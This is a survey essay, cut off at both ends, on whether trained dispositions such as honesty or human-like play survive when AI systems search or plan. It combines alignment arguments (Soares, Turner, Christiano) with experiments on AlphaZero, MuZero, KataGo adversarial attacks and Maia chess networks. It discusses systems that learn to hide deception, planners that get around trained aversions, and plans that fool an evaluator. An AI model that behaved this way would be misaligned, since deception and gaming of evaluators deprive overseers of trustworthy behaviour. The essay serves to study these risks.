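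In terms of search, this reply moves honesty from the policy to the evaluator, where more search would reinforce it. That refutes the claim that planning must overcome every trained disposition, though planning may still overcome a mere reflex. How to train the explicit aim also remains open. Punishing a system for deception also punishes it for getting caught, so it may learn to hide. The critic who pressed this point argued that "never deceive anyone" is harder to teach than "build this device", because it rules out a vast and poorly defined class of behaviour. Training on both might then produce a real aim to build the device and only a collection of reflexes against deception, much as in the story. The defender of the reply granted that if thoughts of deception are unpleasant, checking a plan for deception is unpleasant too, and a system might avoid doing it.

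Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center objected to the story itself, asking why the AI would get around its training by translating the problem into a graph rather than by doing something more mundane. Soares agreed that this was a fair question. A more mundane example would also be easier to look for in real systems.

### Values that decide which plans come up

An explicit aim helps only if it survives the system's search for plans that serve it. The researcher Alex Turner argued in a series of posts in 2022 that it can, as long as the system isn't built to maximise a score. Turner works within shard theory, which describes values as learned influences, or "shards", that become active in certain situations and make certain thoughts and actions more likely.

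Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about how highly his mother would rate his plans. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he learns how his mother's judgment goes wrong. She rates a plan slightly higher if it involves spending time near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on him. Eventually the child finds that if he writes a strange series of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child has no reason to look for plans like that, however clever he becomes.

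The argument runs as follows:

1. A value influences what a system thinks and does next. It is not a formula for scoring finished plans.
2. Planning is itself a series of thoughts, so a system's values influence which plans it considers and when it stops looking.
3. A system that can predict its own thinking can foresee that a plan which merely fools its judgment won't bring about what it values.
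4. Such a system will therefore steer away from plans of that kind, and will consider few of them.
5. Imperfect judgment is good enough as long as nothing is searching for its flaws.

Turner sketches a program that plans how to make diamonds, to show that planning doesn't require comparing every possible plan. The program starts with a plan to do nothing, draws five possible changes from a generative model, and adopts one if it predicts the change will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement.

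The more plans a system considers, the more likely it is to find one that fools its evaluator. Suppose one plan in a million would do so. A system that draws five plans has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding one, while a system that draws a million has a 63 percent chance. Because the system chooses the plan with the highest score, it then picks the one that fools the evaluator. Turner is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar ability, and about 90 percent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. Turner also doesn't expect quantilizers to solve the problem, because someone would have to find a base distribution that mostly contains good plans.

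Turner admits that a system with good values can still make terrible mistakes. The hard-working child, for example, might read that brain surgery cures distraction and ask a friend to operate on him. But that would be an accident, whereas the other child looks for errors on purpose.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner's diamond program already has an evaluator and a loop that looks for plans the evaluator rates highly. Shah agreed that a stronger search, such as one that follows the evaluator's gradient towards higher scores, would be more likely to find plans the evaluator overrates. But that danger comes from changing how the program finds plans, and its values could stay the same. This seems right, and it limits what Turner's argument can show about search. The program is fairly safe because its proposals come from a model that rarely suggests plans the evaluator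 would overrate, and because it considers only a few at a time.

Shah also pointed out that someone first has to instil the right values. If a mother misjudges her son while raising him, he might come to value difficulty itself and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. So the training still needs a reliable judge, even if the finished system doesn't consult one.

Others think the theory fits only immature agents. Richard Ngo complains in *ricraz's Shortform* that its supporters are so keen to reject the picture of a rational maximiser that they neglect how rational agents could emerge from collections of shards. Suppose the hard-working child moves to a tropical island during a pandemic and has to study alone. His old habits, such as walking away from friends who talk about video games, don't help him there. But he can notice what those habits were for, adopt "work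 hard" as a conscious goal and plan for it. He then has a goal to maximise, and the problem of flawed goals returns. Defenders answer that existing values also govern the decision to adopt a goal, and that few kind people stop being kind when they adopt a moral theory. Soares is less confident about what reflection will do. Many people who could never kill a hundred thousand others face to face could still drop a nuclear bomb, and it isn't obvious whether thinking about this would make them care more about distant people or less about those nearby.

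The strength of Turner's argument depends on what controls the search. In AlphaZero, the developers set the number of simulations and the rule for choosing among moves. The policy influences which moves the search explores, but it can't stop the search or prevent a comparison. In a chain of thought, the policy controls all of this, so its dispositions can affect every step. The argument is much stronger for a chain of thought than for a tree search or best-of-N sampling with a separate evaluator.

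### Preserving alignment round by round

AlphaGo Zero's policy learns to imitate the results of its own searches, a step known as distillation, and the next search starts from the improved policy. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, suggested keeping this loop but replacing the tree search with capability amplification, a procedure that makes a system more capable without changing what it is trying to do. For example, a system could break a hard question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers. Or a policy could repeatedly update a set of notes, which would let it think for longer than it can in one step.

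The argument works like a proof by induction, and it needs four things:

1. The first policy is close enough to being aligned, in the sense that it is trying to do what people want.
2. Using the policy many times over produces better decisions than using it once, and those decisions are at least as well aligned.
3. A new policy trained to imitate those decisions is aligned too, including in situations that the training examples didn't cover.
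4. The new policy is again close enough to being aligned to start the next round.

If the last three hold in every round, the system can become very capable and stay aligned. But if each round had a 1 percent chance of spoiling the system's alignment and nothing later repaired it, the chance of still being aligned after 100 rounds would be only 37 percent. Christiano hopes that alignment might also improve, because a policy disposed toward alignment could use extra thinking time to become more aligned. Later rounds could then correct small errors from earlier ones.

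Christiano doesn't expect AlphaGo Zero's own search to meet the requirement. He writes that using Monte Carlo tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. When a reader asked how he could know this, another reader replied that the search maximises whatever score it has, and that maximising a slightly wrong score hard enough leads to bad results. Christiano and Soares therefore agree about strong search for a simple goal, but differ over whether other ways of using computation are safer.

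Readers of Christiano's post pointed out that ordinary supervised training does not guarantee that a distilled policy will have the same goals as the system it imitates. One commenter called this the hardest part of the approach. Christiano has proposed adversarial training, formal verification and tools for looking inside networks as possible remedies. In another post from 2017, he estimated a chance of perhaps as high as 50 percent that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless agents as capable as the best of their kind. The commenter was more pessimistic about how long this would take. He gave a 5 percent chance that building a generally capable, aligned system this way would take at most twice as long as building one without safety restrictions, and a 30 percent chance that it would take at most ten times as long.

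A different objection applies even without retraining. Every completed game of Go has a winner, even if both players move at random, so the result provides an independent check on a bad policy. A system that thinks for longer about an ethical question has no comparable check. A respondent in the discussion accepted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this respect and more likely to be stable. The difference is smaller within a single search, however, because most of the lines that AlphaGo Zero examines in the middle of a game end in a value estimate rather than a win or loss.

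Byrnes describes the same gap. A chess program can detect checkmate with certainty, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof, but moral philosophy, law and business have no such test. People make progress in these fields partly through what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which can improve with practice. Whether longer thinking makes a system more honest may therefore depend on whether it can recognise its own bad reasoning. If it can't, it may use the extra time to build on its mistakes.

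### Whether AlphaGo is a pure consequentialist

All of this assumes that AlphaGo and its successors are good examples of planning by consequences. *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, a December 2023 LessWrong post by faul_sname, questioned that assumption. It describes AlphaGo's policy network as an "adaptation executor", meaning that it carries out habits that worked in the past without aiming at any result. faul_sname was surprised that AlphaGo played better with this network than with its other parts alone.

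The case against treating AlphaGo as a pure consequentialist can be put like this:

1. A pure consequentialist chooses actions only by predicting and comparing their results.
2. AlphaGo's policy network doesn't predict results. It recognises which moves are normal in a given position.
3. AlphaGo plays much better with its policy network than without it.
4. Some of AlphaGo's strength therefore comes from learned habit, and its success doesn't show that a planner would do better without habits.

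If the same is true of other capable systems, they will need to keep their learned habits to perform well. Honesty or a human-like style might then survive as part of the set of habits the system needs.

Several people who answered the post thought that this misunderstands what the policy does. It only estimates which moves are worth exploring, which it can do without knowing whether a particular move will work. A move can be worth exploring even if it would be a poor choice to play at once. Suppose an ordinary move wins 60 percent of the time, while a certain kind of daring move wins 90 percent of the time in one position out of ten and 10 percent of the time in the rest. Playing the daring move without looking ahead wins only 18 percent of the time. But if a search examines the daring move first and can tell which positions favor it, playing it only in those positions and the ordinary move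 in the rest wins 63 percent of the time.

This fits AlphaGo Zero and its successors better than the original AlphaGo. The later programs train their policies to predict how much of the search will go to each move, but AlphaGo's prior predicted human moves, which are only a rough guide to what is worth examining. Either way, the program has a fixed amount of time before it must move, and the policy saves time. One person who answered guessed that AlphaGo would play even better without its elaborate policy network if its search had about 40 times as much computing power, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

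An article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, argues more generally that the best way to predict AlphaGo's moves is to ask which moves will lead to a win, regardless of how AlphaGo computes them. Anyone who could predict a systematic departure from such moves would have found a weakness in AlphaGo's play.

That suggests a test. If a policy's style survives search, someone who knows the style should be able to predict the program's moves better than someone who knows only which moves are strongest. In the two-action example above, this would be true below about 600 simulations, when the program still prefers the habitual but slightly worse action. It would also be true whenever several moves are equally good, because the formula for the visit counts gives equally valued moves exactly the shares that the policy gave them, no matter how long the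 search runs. A program could therefore play perfectly and still have a recognisable style, as long as the style only affects its choices between equally good moves.

### Predictions for a larger search budget

These positions imply different results for an experiment that increases only the amount of search and keeps the policy and the evaluator fixed. The experiment should use a disposition that the evaluator doesn't share, because search would strengthen a shared one. None of their proponents stated predictions in quite these terms, so the table gives what their arguments imply.

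| Position | Expected effect of more search | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Soares: planning gets around trained aversions | The system more often reaches results that its training discouraged, if they raise its score, and does so through steps that look ordinary to the policy | A very capable planner keeps passing up such results |
| Turner: values shape which plans come up | Dispositions last when the policy proposes and judges its own plans, but weaken when a separate procedure searches for high scores | Dispositions weaken even when the policy does all the planning itself |
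| Christiano: alignment can survive each round | Tree search for a simple goal makes behaviour worse, while longer thinking by a nearly aligned policy keeps it as good or improves it | Longer thinking makes a nearly aligned policy behave worse |
| faul_sname: AlphaGo depends on learned habit | The policy's habits continue to affect both the choice of actions and the quality of play | Systems with different policies and the same evaluator come to choose the same actions |

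On the view that AlphaGo's policy only guides exploration, a better policy saves computation but doesn't change which action a long enough search chooses, because the weight on the policy's prior keeps falling as the search continues. This view predicts the result in the last cell, except where actions are equally good.

Turner and Christiano make similar predictions about longer chains of thought, but for different reasons. Turner's argument implies that a disposition will persist, whether good or bad, as long as it influences the planning. Christiano's argument applies only to a policy that starts out close to aligned, and it allows for improvement. An experiment with a fixed policy can test only half of Christiano's proposal, because it leaves out distillation.

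Soares's position is the hardest to test. He expects trained honesty to seem reliable in weaker systems and to fail only when a system becomes much more general, so he wouldn't count a weaker model's good behaviour as evidence against him. He acknowledges that this is inconvenient and that people who doubt him now will probably still doubt him until it is too late. He says he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify those levels. If a trained disposition weakened steadily as the search budget grew, that would support his account of how planning gets around training, but a disposition that held steady would count against him only if the system was already good at solving problems unlike any in its training.

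## Experiments on when search improves on the policy and when it misleads

Researchers can partly test when search improves on a policy by having programs play games with different amounts of search but the same network, then counting wins or points. The game's rules determine the score independently of the value network's predictions, so the results show whether overruling the policy helped. Most of the experiments date from 2016 to 2024 and use AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero or KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by AlphaZero's method.

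### How often search overrides the policy, and what that gains

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, counted how often KataGo's search chose the move that its network had ranked first. They ran four networks over four complete games, from a famous game of 1846 to a recent amateur one, and used 100,000 visits per position in their experiments. The search chose the network's top move in 53 to 64 percent of positions, so it overrode the policy in roughly two out of five.

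In the three games between strong players, the larger and longer-trained network agreed with its search most often, which makes sense because KataGo trains its policy to predict what the search will choose. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also took one random position from each of 915 games between strong amateurs and measured the KL divergence between the policy and the visit counts. The stronger network's divergence was smaller on average, but its largest values were more extreme. Training seems to make overrides rarer without eliminating the drastic ones.

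Some of these overrides must be choices between moves that are about equally good. Playing strength is a better measure of how much the overrides matter. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated it for the strongest KataGo network of 2022 in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Without search, the network played like a weak professional, with an Elo rating of about 2,738. Eight simulations per move added about 325 points, and 512 simulations added about 1,762, raising the rating to 4,500. The best human player at the time was rated 3,845.

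Wang and colleagues got these numbers from games among KataGo networks and from a chain of comparisons with ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. These comparisons work only if strength is transitive, meaning that a program that beats a strong player also beats everyone that player beats. This is a reasonable assumption for ordinary opponents, but the adversary they trained against KataGo violates it badly.

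### Search during training and search afterwards

Go may be unusually favourable to search. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studied MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pacman with changeable mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and the control of three different simulated bodies.

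MuZero uses search to compute the targets its policy learns to imitate, to choose actions while gathering training data, and to choose actions after training. Hamrick and colleagues built five variants that use search for only some of these purposes. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 percent and full MuZero gets 100 percent.

| Search for policy targets | Search for actions in training | Search at test time | Median score |
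|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

An agent that searched throughout training but played from its policy without search at test time reached 90.3 percent. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the program swings up a jointed pendulum. This is probably because the policy was trained throughout to imitate search results, so overriding it with search could improve little in most tasks.

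Hamrick and colleagues also varied the test-time search budget on the tasks other than Go. At the usual budget, 50 simulations for most tasks, agents with search beat agents without it by 7.4 percentage points. With 625 simulations, the agents with search scored 4.7 points lower than at the usual budget. The extra search slightly improved performance on Acrobot and Sokoban, worsened it on the simplified Pacman, and had no clear effect on the other tasks.

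When Hamrick and colleagues let the same MuZero agents plan with the real simulator instead of the learned model, larger search budgets raised the median score by only about 2 points. This suggests that the learned model's small errors, which add up over a long line of play, are not the main reason larger budgets help so little. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with a score that more than doubled at 625 simulations. Part of that gain may come from information hidden from players, since the simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible.

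The results were similar when agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 Pacman mazes had to play in new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and then hurt performance. Search helped more with the simulator, a perfect model of the game, especially when the agent had trained on few mazes. But even with the simulator, scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, and they were falling by 3,125 simulations.

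### Why ignoring the prior fails

The clearest evidence of what else was wrong comes from breadth-first search, which tries every action, then every reply, in a fixed order, ignoring the policy's probabilities. The program then takes the action with the highest value. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of search try each one once. Any amount of this search sharply lowered scores, even with the real simulator, and in Sokoban the agent did substantially worse than if it had just followed its policy.

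When the simulator is perfect, this search relies on only one learned part, the value network, so the fault must lie there. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the values are least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes. MuZero learns its values from positions it has reached, and it seldom reaches positions that follow an action to which the policy gives a 1 percent probability.

A made-up example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the best of five actions is worth 0.5 and the value network estimates it correctly. The other four are worth 0, but the agent has rarely tried them, and the network's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. At least one of the four then has a 50 percent chance of looking better than the best action. If the errors were a fifth of that size, the chance would be about one in a million.

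A search that uses the prior resists such errors, but its resistance weakens as the number of simulations grows. If the best action has a prior of 0.96 and a bad action with a prior of 0.01 is wrongly valued at 0.6, the formula for the visit counts, with c at 1.25, implies that the bad action overtakes the best one in visits after about 560 simulations, unless looking further ahead corrects the estimate. A bigger budget therefore gives the search more chances to correct a wrong estimate, but it also reduces the weight of the prior, which had kept that estimate from deciding the move.

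*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports the same weakness in MuZero's learned model. The researchers trained a total of 80 agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, on Lunar Lander and on the Atari game Breakout. From positions the agents reached in play, they tried every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) and compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the sequence earned. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error, and this pattern seemed to get stronger with more training.

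In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave poor evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can discover, because a longer search won't find a better policy if the model's estimates don't show it to be better.

He and colleagues then tested planning. To isolate the model, they removed the value network and scored positions by playing random actions inside the model. They also ran the search with a uniform prior, which treats all actions alike. This uniform search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but far less well than with a true model of the task. With the learned prior restored, enough planning beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no amount did in Breakout. They also confirmed in Cart Pole that the learned prior kept the simulated action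 sequences closer to the policy's usual choices, and that the model made smaller errors along those sequences.

Several people who answered faul_sname argued that AlphaGo's policy only saves time, so a long enough search could do without it. That seems right when the search has accurate estimates. As He and colleagues added simulations, the advantage of the learned prior tended to shrink with a true model but didn't shrink quickly with the learned model, which suggests that the prior was doing something besides saving time. When estimates are poor away from familiar play, the policy also keeps the search near familiar play, where the estimates are better.

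### When the policy and the value network disagree

AlphaZero trains its policy to match the search and its value network to match the results of games, but training does not penalise contradictions between them. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) looked for contradictions in games that computers have solved, where the true value of a position is known. In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero soon played perfectly, but its value network was badly wrong about some positions, mostly ones it had rarely or never visited. In some of these, the policy picked a winning move while the value network predicted a loss.

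To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turned the values into a second policy, which gives each move a probability proportional to the exponential of the value it leads to. They took the KL divergence between AlphaZero's search-based policy and this one. In larger games, they looked for bad cases by making AlphaZero play the move its search rated lowest, and kept the endgame positions with large value errors. They found 10,241 such positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, with an average divergence of 1.41, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 0.975.

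Those averages describe failures that the researchers deliberately searched for, so they aren't typical of normal play. The measure also exaggerates disagreement, because values lie between −1 and 1 and the second policy therefore cannot favour one move over another by more than about 7.4 to 1. In a Connect Four position with one winning move and six losing ones, a perfect policy and perfect values would still have a divergence of 0.59.

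The value errors themselves are harder to dismiss. Grupen and colleagues report squared errors, so a confident prediction of a loss in a won position counts as 4. The average error was 2.63 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 2.36 in Connect Four. They reduced these to 1.20 and 1.29 with two changes to the training. The program sometimes chose moves by value alone, and it also trained on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions when the copies' values didn't match.

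Grupen and colleagues point out that search hides such faults, because a program can play perfectly while its value network is wrong about positions that the search normally avoids. Testing the finished program in ordinary games won't reveal them.

### Better proposals or better evaluation

AlphaGo's search worked better with the human-trained policy as its prior than with the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues report that the self-play policy, without search, won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The advantage of the human-trained prior is a 2016 finding from one program, so it doesn't show that human-trained priors are generally best for search.

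The same paper shows how much the value network depends on its training data. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, it memorised the outcomes, with a squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When they instead used 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, the error on new positions fell to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on the training set. A version that scored positions half by the value network and half by fast playouts won at least 95 percent of games against versions that used only one of the two. Presumably the two methods make different mistakes, so combining them cancels some of the errors that would otherwise reach the search.

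Recent work on improved priors also suggests that the evaluator matters. In the master's thesis *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations*, Rajamäe (2026) trained several chess programs with the Gumbel method. Some of them also learned from Stockfish's moves, which improved the prior. The programs given Stockfish's moves won between 65.5 and 78 percent of their games against a program trained only by self-play, though they had the advantage of more than a million expert moves.

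Rajamäe then had each program play 1,000 games against itself. In every position, Stockfish graded the move that the search chose and the move that the prior ranked first by centipawn loss, the value a move gives away in hundredths of a pawn. Rajamäe sorted the positions by how much the results beneath the chosen move varied during the search.

| Program and positions | Average loss, search's move | Average loss, prior's first choice |
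|---|---|---|
| Self-play only, steadier half | 67.6 | 78.4 |
| Self-play only, most uncertain 5% | 202.0 | 194.7 |
| Prior corrected by Stockfish, steadier half | 49.7 | 59.0 |
| Prior corrected by Stockfish, most uncertain 5% | 210.2 | 183.3 |

Search improved on the prior where the value estimates were steady, but mostly did worse than the prior where they weren't. In the most uncertain positions, the prior had a lower median loss than search in all four programs that Rajamäe analysed, and a lower average loss in three. Training with Stockfish had improved the prior, but the value estimates largely decided the move in these positions, so the improvement had little effect where it was most needed. The rule by Oren and colleagues would give the prior more weight in these positions, because it strengthens the prior when an estimate is uncertain.

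This doesn't contradict the guarantee behind the Gumbel method, which assumes accurate evaluation and compares the search with a move drawn at random from the policy, an easier standard to beat than the policy's first choice. The result also calls for caution because the programs were weak, with ratings of about 1,190 among the bots on the chess site Lichess, and Rajamäe notes that the random noise the method adds may explain some of the bad moves. Centipawn loss also penalizes careless moves in positions that are still easily won, although training a program only to win doesn't discourage them.

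### When the surroundings change

An evaluator that was accurate in training can also become inaccurate when the environment changes. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero agents to cross a small grid with two walls, each with a gap near one end, and then moved the gaps. The search used a correct map of the new maze, so only the policy and the values were wrong.

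When both gaps switched sides, the agents did badly, and even a relatively large planning budget barely helped. Dropping the prior helped in some of the changed mazes, but results stayed far below what the same network could achieve with a better search. The search still relied on the old values, so it kept returning to places where there used to be a gap. An agent that walks into a wall in this maze stays where it is and receives no penalty. Only the discount of 5 percent per step lowers the value of such a path, and it takes 14 wasted steps to cut that value in half.

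In Tamassia and Böhmer's remedy, the search always follows the highest value, keeps the useful part of its tree from one move to the next, and deletes any action that leads back to a square already visited on the same line of search. This version was nearly optimal even with a small simulation budget. Without the deletions, its score on the reversed mazes dropped to about zero at every budget they tested, so adding simulations didn't make up for their absence. But the mazes are tiny and fully predictable, and a loop is much harder to define when positions vary continuously.

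### A blind spot that search inherits

The failures above arose by accident, but Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for failures in KataGo. They trained an adversary, a separate program that learns only to beat one fixed version of KataGo, using 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary loses to human amateurs, yet it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, enough search for KataGo to play well above the level of the best humans.

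That version of KataGo included a rule that Wang and colleagues had added to stop an earlier adversary, which had beaten the raw network in 99.9 percent of games. The rule forbade one kind of move until that move could no longer affect the result. With the rule in place, the earlier adversary lost all 1,000 test games. But a new adversary trained against the protected program found a different and much more effective attack. The rule also forbids the right move in some positions.

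Without the rule, the adversary won 97.3 percent of games at 4,096 visits, 82 percent at one million and 72 percent at ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 84 percent. Search helps, but Wang and colleagues conclude that it "will not produce fully robust agents on its own".

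The search has the same weakness because it scores unfinished lines with the same value network. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicted that it would win with more than 99 percent confidence, and it often changed its estimate only one move before the decisive loss. Averaging over many positions doesn't correct this error. If 100 positions have independent errors of about 0.5, their average is off by only about 0.05, but if the network makes the same error of 0.5 on all of them, the average is still off by 0.5. The search gets a correct value only from lines long enough to reach the point where the loss is obvious. The policy learned from the same self-play games, so it may not direct the search to those lines.

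People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. That fits Turner's argument that an imperfect evaluator can be good enough until something searches for its flaws. Here, the search for flaws came from outside KataGo. KataGo's own search was for good moves, and it used the evaluator's mistaken estimates without correcting them.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions of the kind it misjudged. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its success after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later networks from this programme and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's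 usual type of network with a vision transformer. New adversaries beat all three defences. In the table, every network after the first faces an adversary trained or retrained after the defence was in place.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on known weak positions | 4,096 | 47% |
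| May 2023, trained on known weak positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more of this training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows don't form a clean trend. The defences made KataGo harder to beat at high visit counts. Still, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the nine-round network, and it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits.

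The nine rounds also show when search does protect a program. After each round, KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against when it used at least 16 visits per move, but it remained vulnerable with very few visits. Once training had taught the network to evaluate a threat more accurately, a little search was enough. The network again misjudged new variants, which human players find no harder to handle, and much larger searches often failed against them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore such positions.

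### Skill and norms

In every one of these experiments, the search's overrides were only as good as its evaluator. This gives designers a practical reason to keep a search close to its policy, even if they have no wish to preserve the policy's dispositions. If training has taught a policy to avoid some action, an evaluator that learns from that policy's behaviour will have few examples of what follows from it. A search that overrides the aversion may then be relying on the evaluator where it is least accurate.

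That is an inference, because the experiments measured skill. The programs had to win games, reach goals or collect points, and none had a trained norm that conflicted with a higher score. Experiments with searches anchored to human play come closer to testing a disposition, and work on the over-optimisation of reward models tests how a faulty evaluator affects language. In Go, the final score eventually exposes a bad evaluation, but a wrongly overridden refusal might never show up in the score, and the system could go on treating it as a success.

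## Whether human-like play survives search

Search might override a chess network's tendency to imitate people. The network's policy has learned which moves people tend to play, including mistakes, while search looks for moves that win. Researchers can add search to the network and count how often the system still picks the move a person made in the same position. Honesty and refusal are much harder to score, so human-like play is the clearest test so far of whether a trained disposition survives search.

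### Networks that imitate chess players

The best-known networks of this kind are called Maia. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine of them, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band. The lowest band starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900, and the average rating on the site was 1525. Maia uses the same type of network as AlphaZero, but its policy learns to predict the move a person played, and its value output learns to predict whether that person won. The tests used 10,000 games from each band, excluding opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

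Each Maia network best predicted the moves of players close to the rating band it had trained on, and the most accurate network matched 52.9 percent of moves. Stockfish matched 33 to 41 percent, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched 46 percent at most. Leela learned without human games, so its matches come from positions where a strong program and a person choose the same move, often because only one move makes sense. Only Maia's lead of about 7 points over Leela seems to come from imitation, so a loss of 3 or 4 points would be large.

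Searching less makes a chess engine weaker but not more human-like, because its mistakes differ from the ones people make. Chess sites often weaken Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how many moves ahead it looks, yet the versions with the deepest search were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones.

Adding search seemed to make Maia worse at matching human moves. With 10 simulations per move, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more simulations made no further difference. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore had Maia play directly from its policy, without search.

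### Search with a stronger prior

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, got the opposite result with different search settings. They ran 50 simulations per move with three of the Maia networks and varied c, the constant that sets how much weight the search gives the prior relative to the values it finds. They did the same in Go with a network they had trained on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each system's first choice matched the human's move.

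| Network | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The standard error is about 0.1 points, so the gain for Maia1100 is barely detectable, but the other gains are clear. Maia1900 and the Go network match people best at c = 2, where Maia1100 already does worse than it did without search. At c = 0.5, search makes all four networks less human-like, and Maia1100 drops close to Leela's best of 46 percent.

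With 50 simulations, the formula for the visit counts gives a penalty λ of about c/7 for moving away from the policy. Suppose the policy gives one move 70 percent and another 30 percent. The search switches to the second move only if its chance of winning is higher by about 29 percentage points at c = 5, 11 points at c = 2, or 3 points at c = 0.5 (ignoring draws). A player rated 1100 will often notice that a natural-looking move loses a piece, but not that it lowers the chance of winning by three points. At c = 0.5, the search acts on differences that small, and its choices stop resembling the player's. Stronger players notice smaller differences, and Jacob and colleagues also give this as the reason the best value of c falls as ratings rise.

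That explains the losses, and the gains probably arise because people plan too. A policy that picks a move in one step has trouble reproducing decisions that people reach by looking ahead, and a little search helps it do so. If so, search should help more when people have more time to think, and it did. The gain for Maia1900 was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move, although the second figure has a standard error of about half a point. For Maia1500, the gain rose from 0.2 to 0.7 points. Search also helped more when a Maia network had to predict players stronger than those it had learned from.

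An override can bring a system closer to the disposition its developers wanted. Here they wanted human-like play, which the policy imitated imperfectly, and some overrides made the play more human-like.

The improvement extends beyond the first choice. Jacob and colleagues also measured the probability each system gave to the move the person played. For Maia1900, the geometric mean of this probability works out at 23.7 percent without search, 24.2 percent at c = 2 and 21.7 percent at c = 0.5. They computed the probabilities from the formula because the search sometimes never visited the human's move.

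Search also made the programs much stronger. At c = 2, Maia1900 with search scored 88 percent against Maia1900 without it, and matched people better. At c = 0.5, it scored 94 percent and matched people only 0.8 points less than the policy alone did. Search can therefore make a network that imitates fairly good players much stronger before its play becomes any less human-like.

It isn't fully clear why McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg saw such a large loss. Jacob and colleagues attribute it to the settings of a standard engine, but Maia1100 lost only 3.7 points even with the weakest anchoring they tested. The value that a search assigns to untried moves may also matter. Jacob and colleagues gave these moves the average value of those already tried, and they note that other programs use very different rules, often without documenting them.

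Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about stronger search. First, the value estimates were learned from the same human games as the policy, so they probably reflected some human misjudgments. More accurate estimates might have pulled the system further from human play. Second, every search used 50 simulations. According to the formula, going from 50 simulations to 800 with c fixed at 2 weakens the penalty as much as cutting c to 0.5 at 50 simulations. At that lower setting of c, every network matched human play less well than it did without search. Raising c to 8 could compensate for the longer search, but this is only a prediction, because a longer search also changes the value estimates.

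### Search and the strongest players

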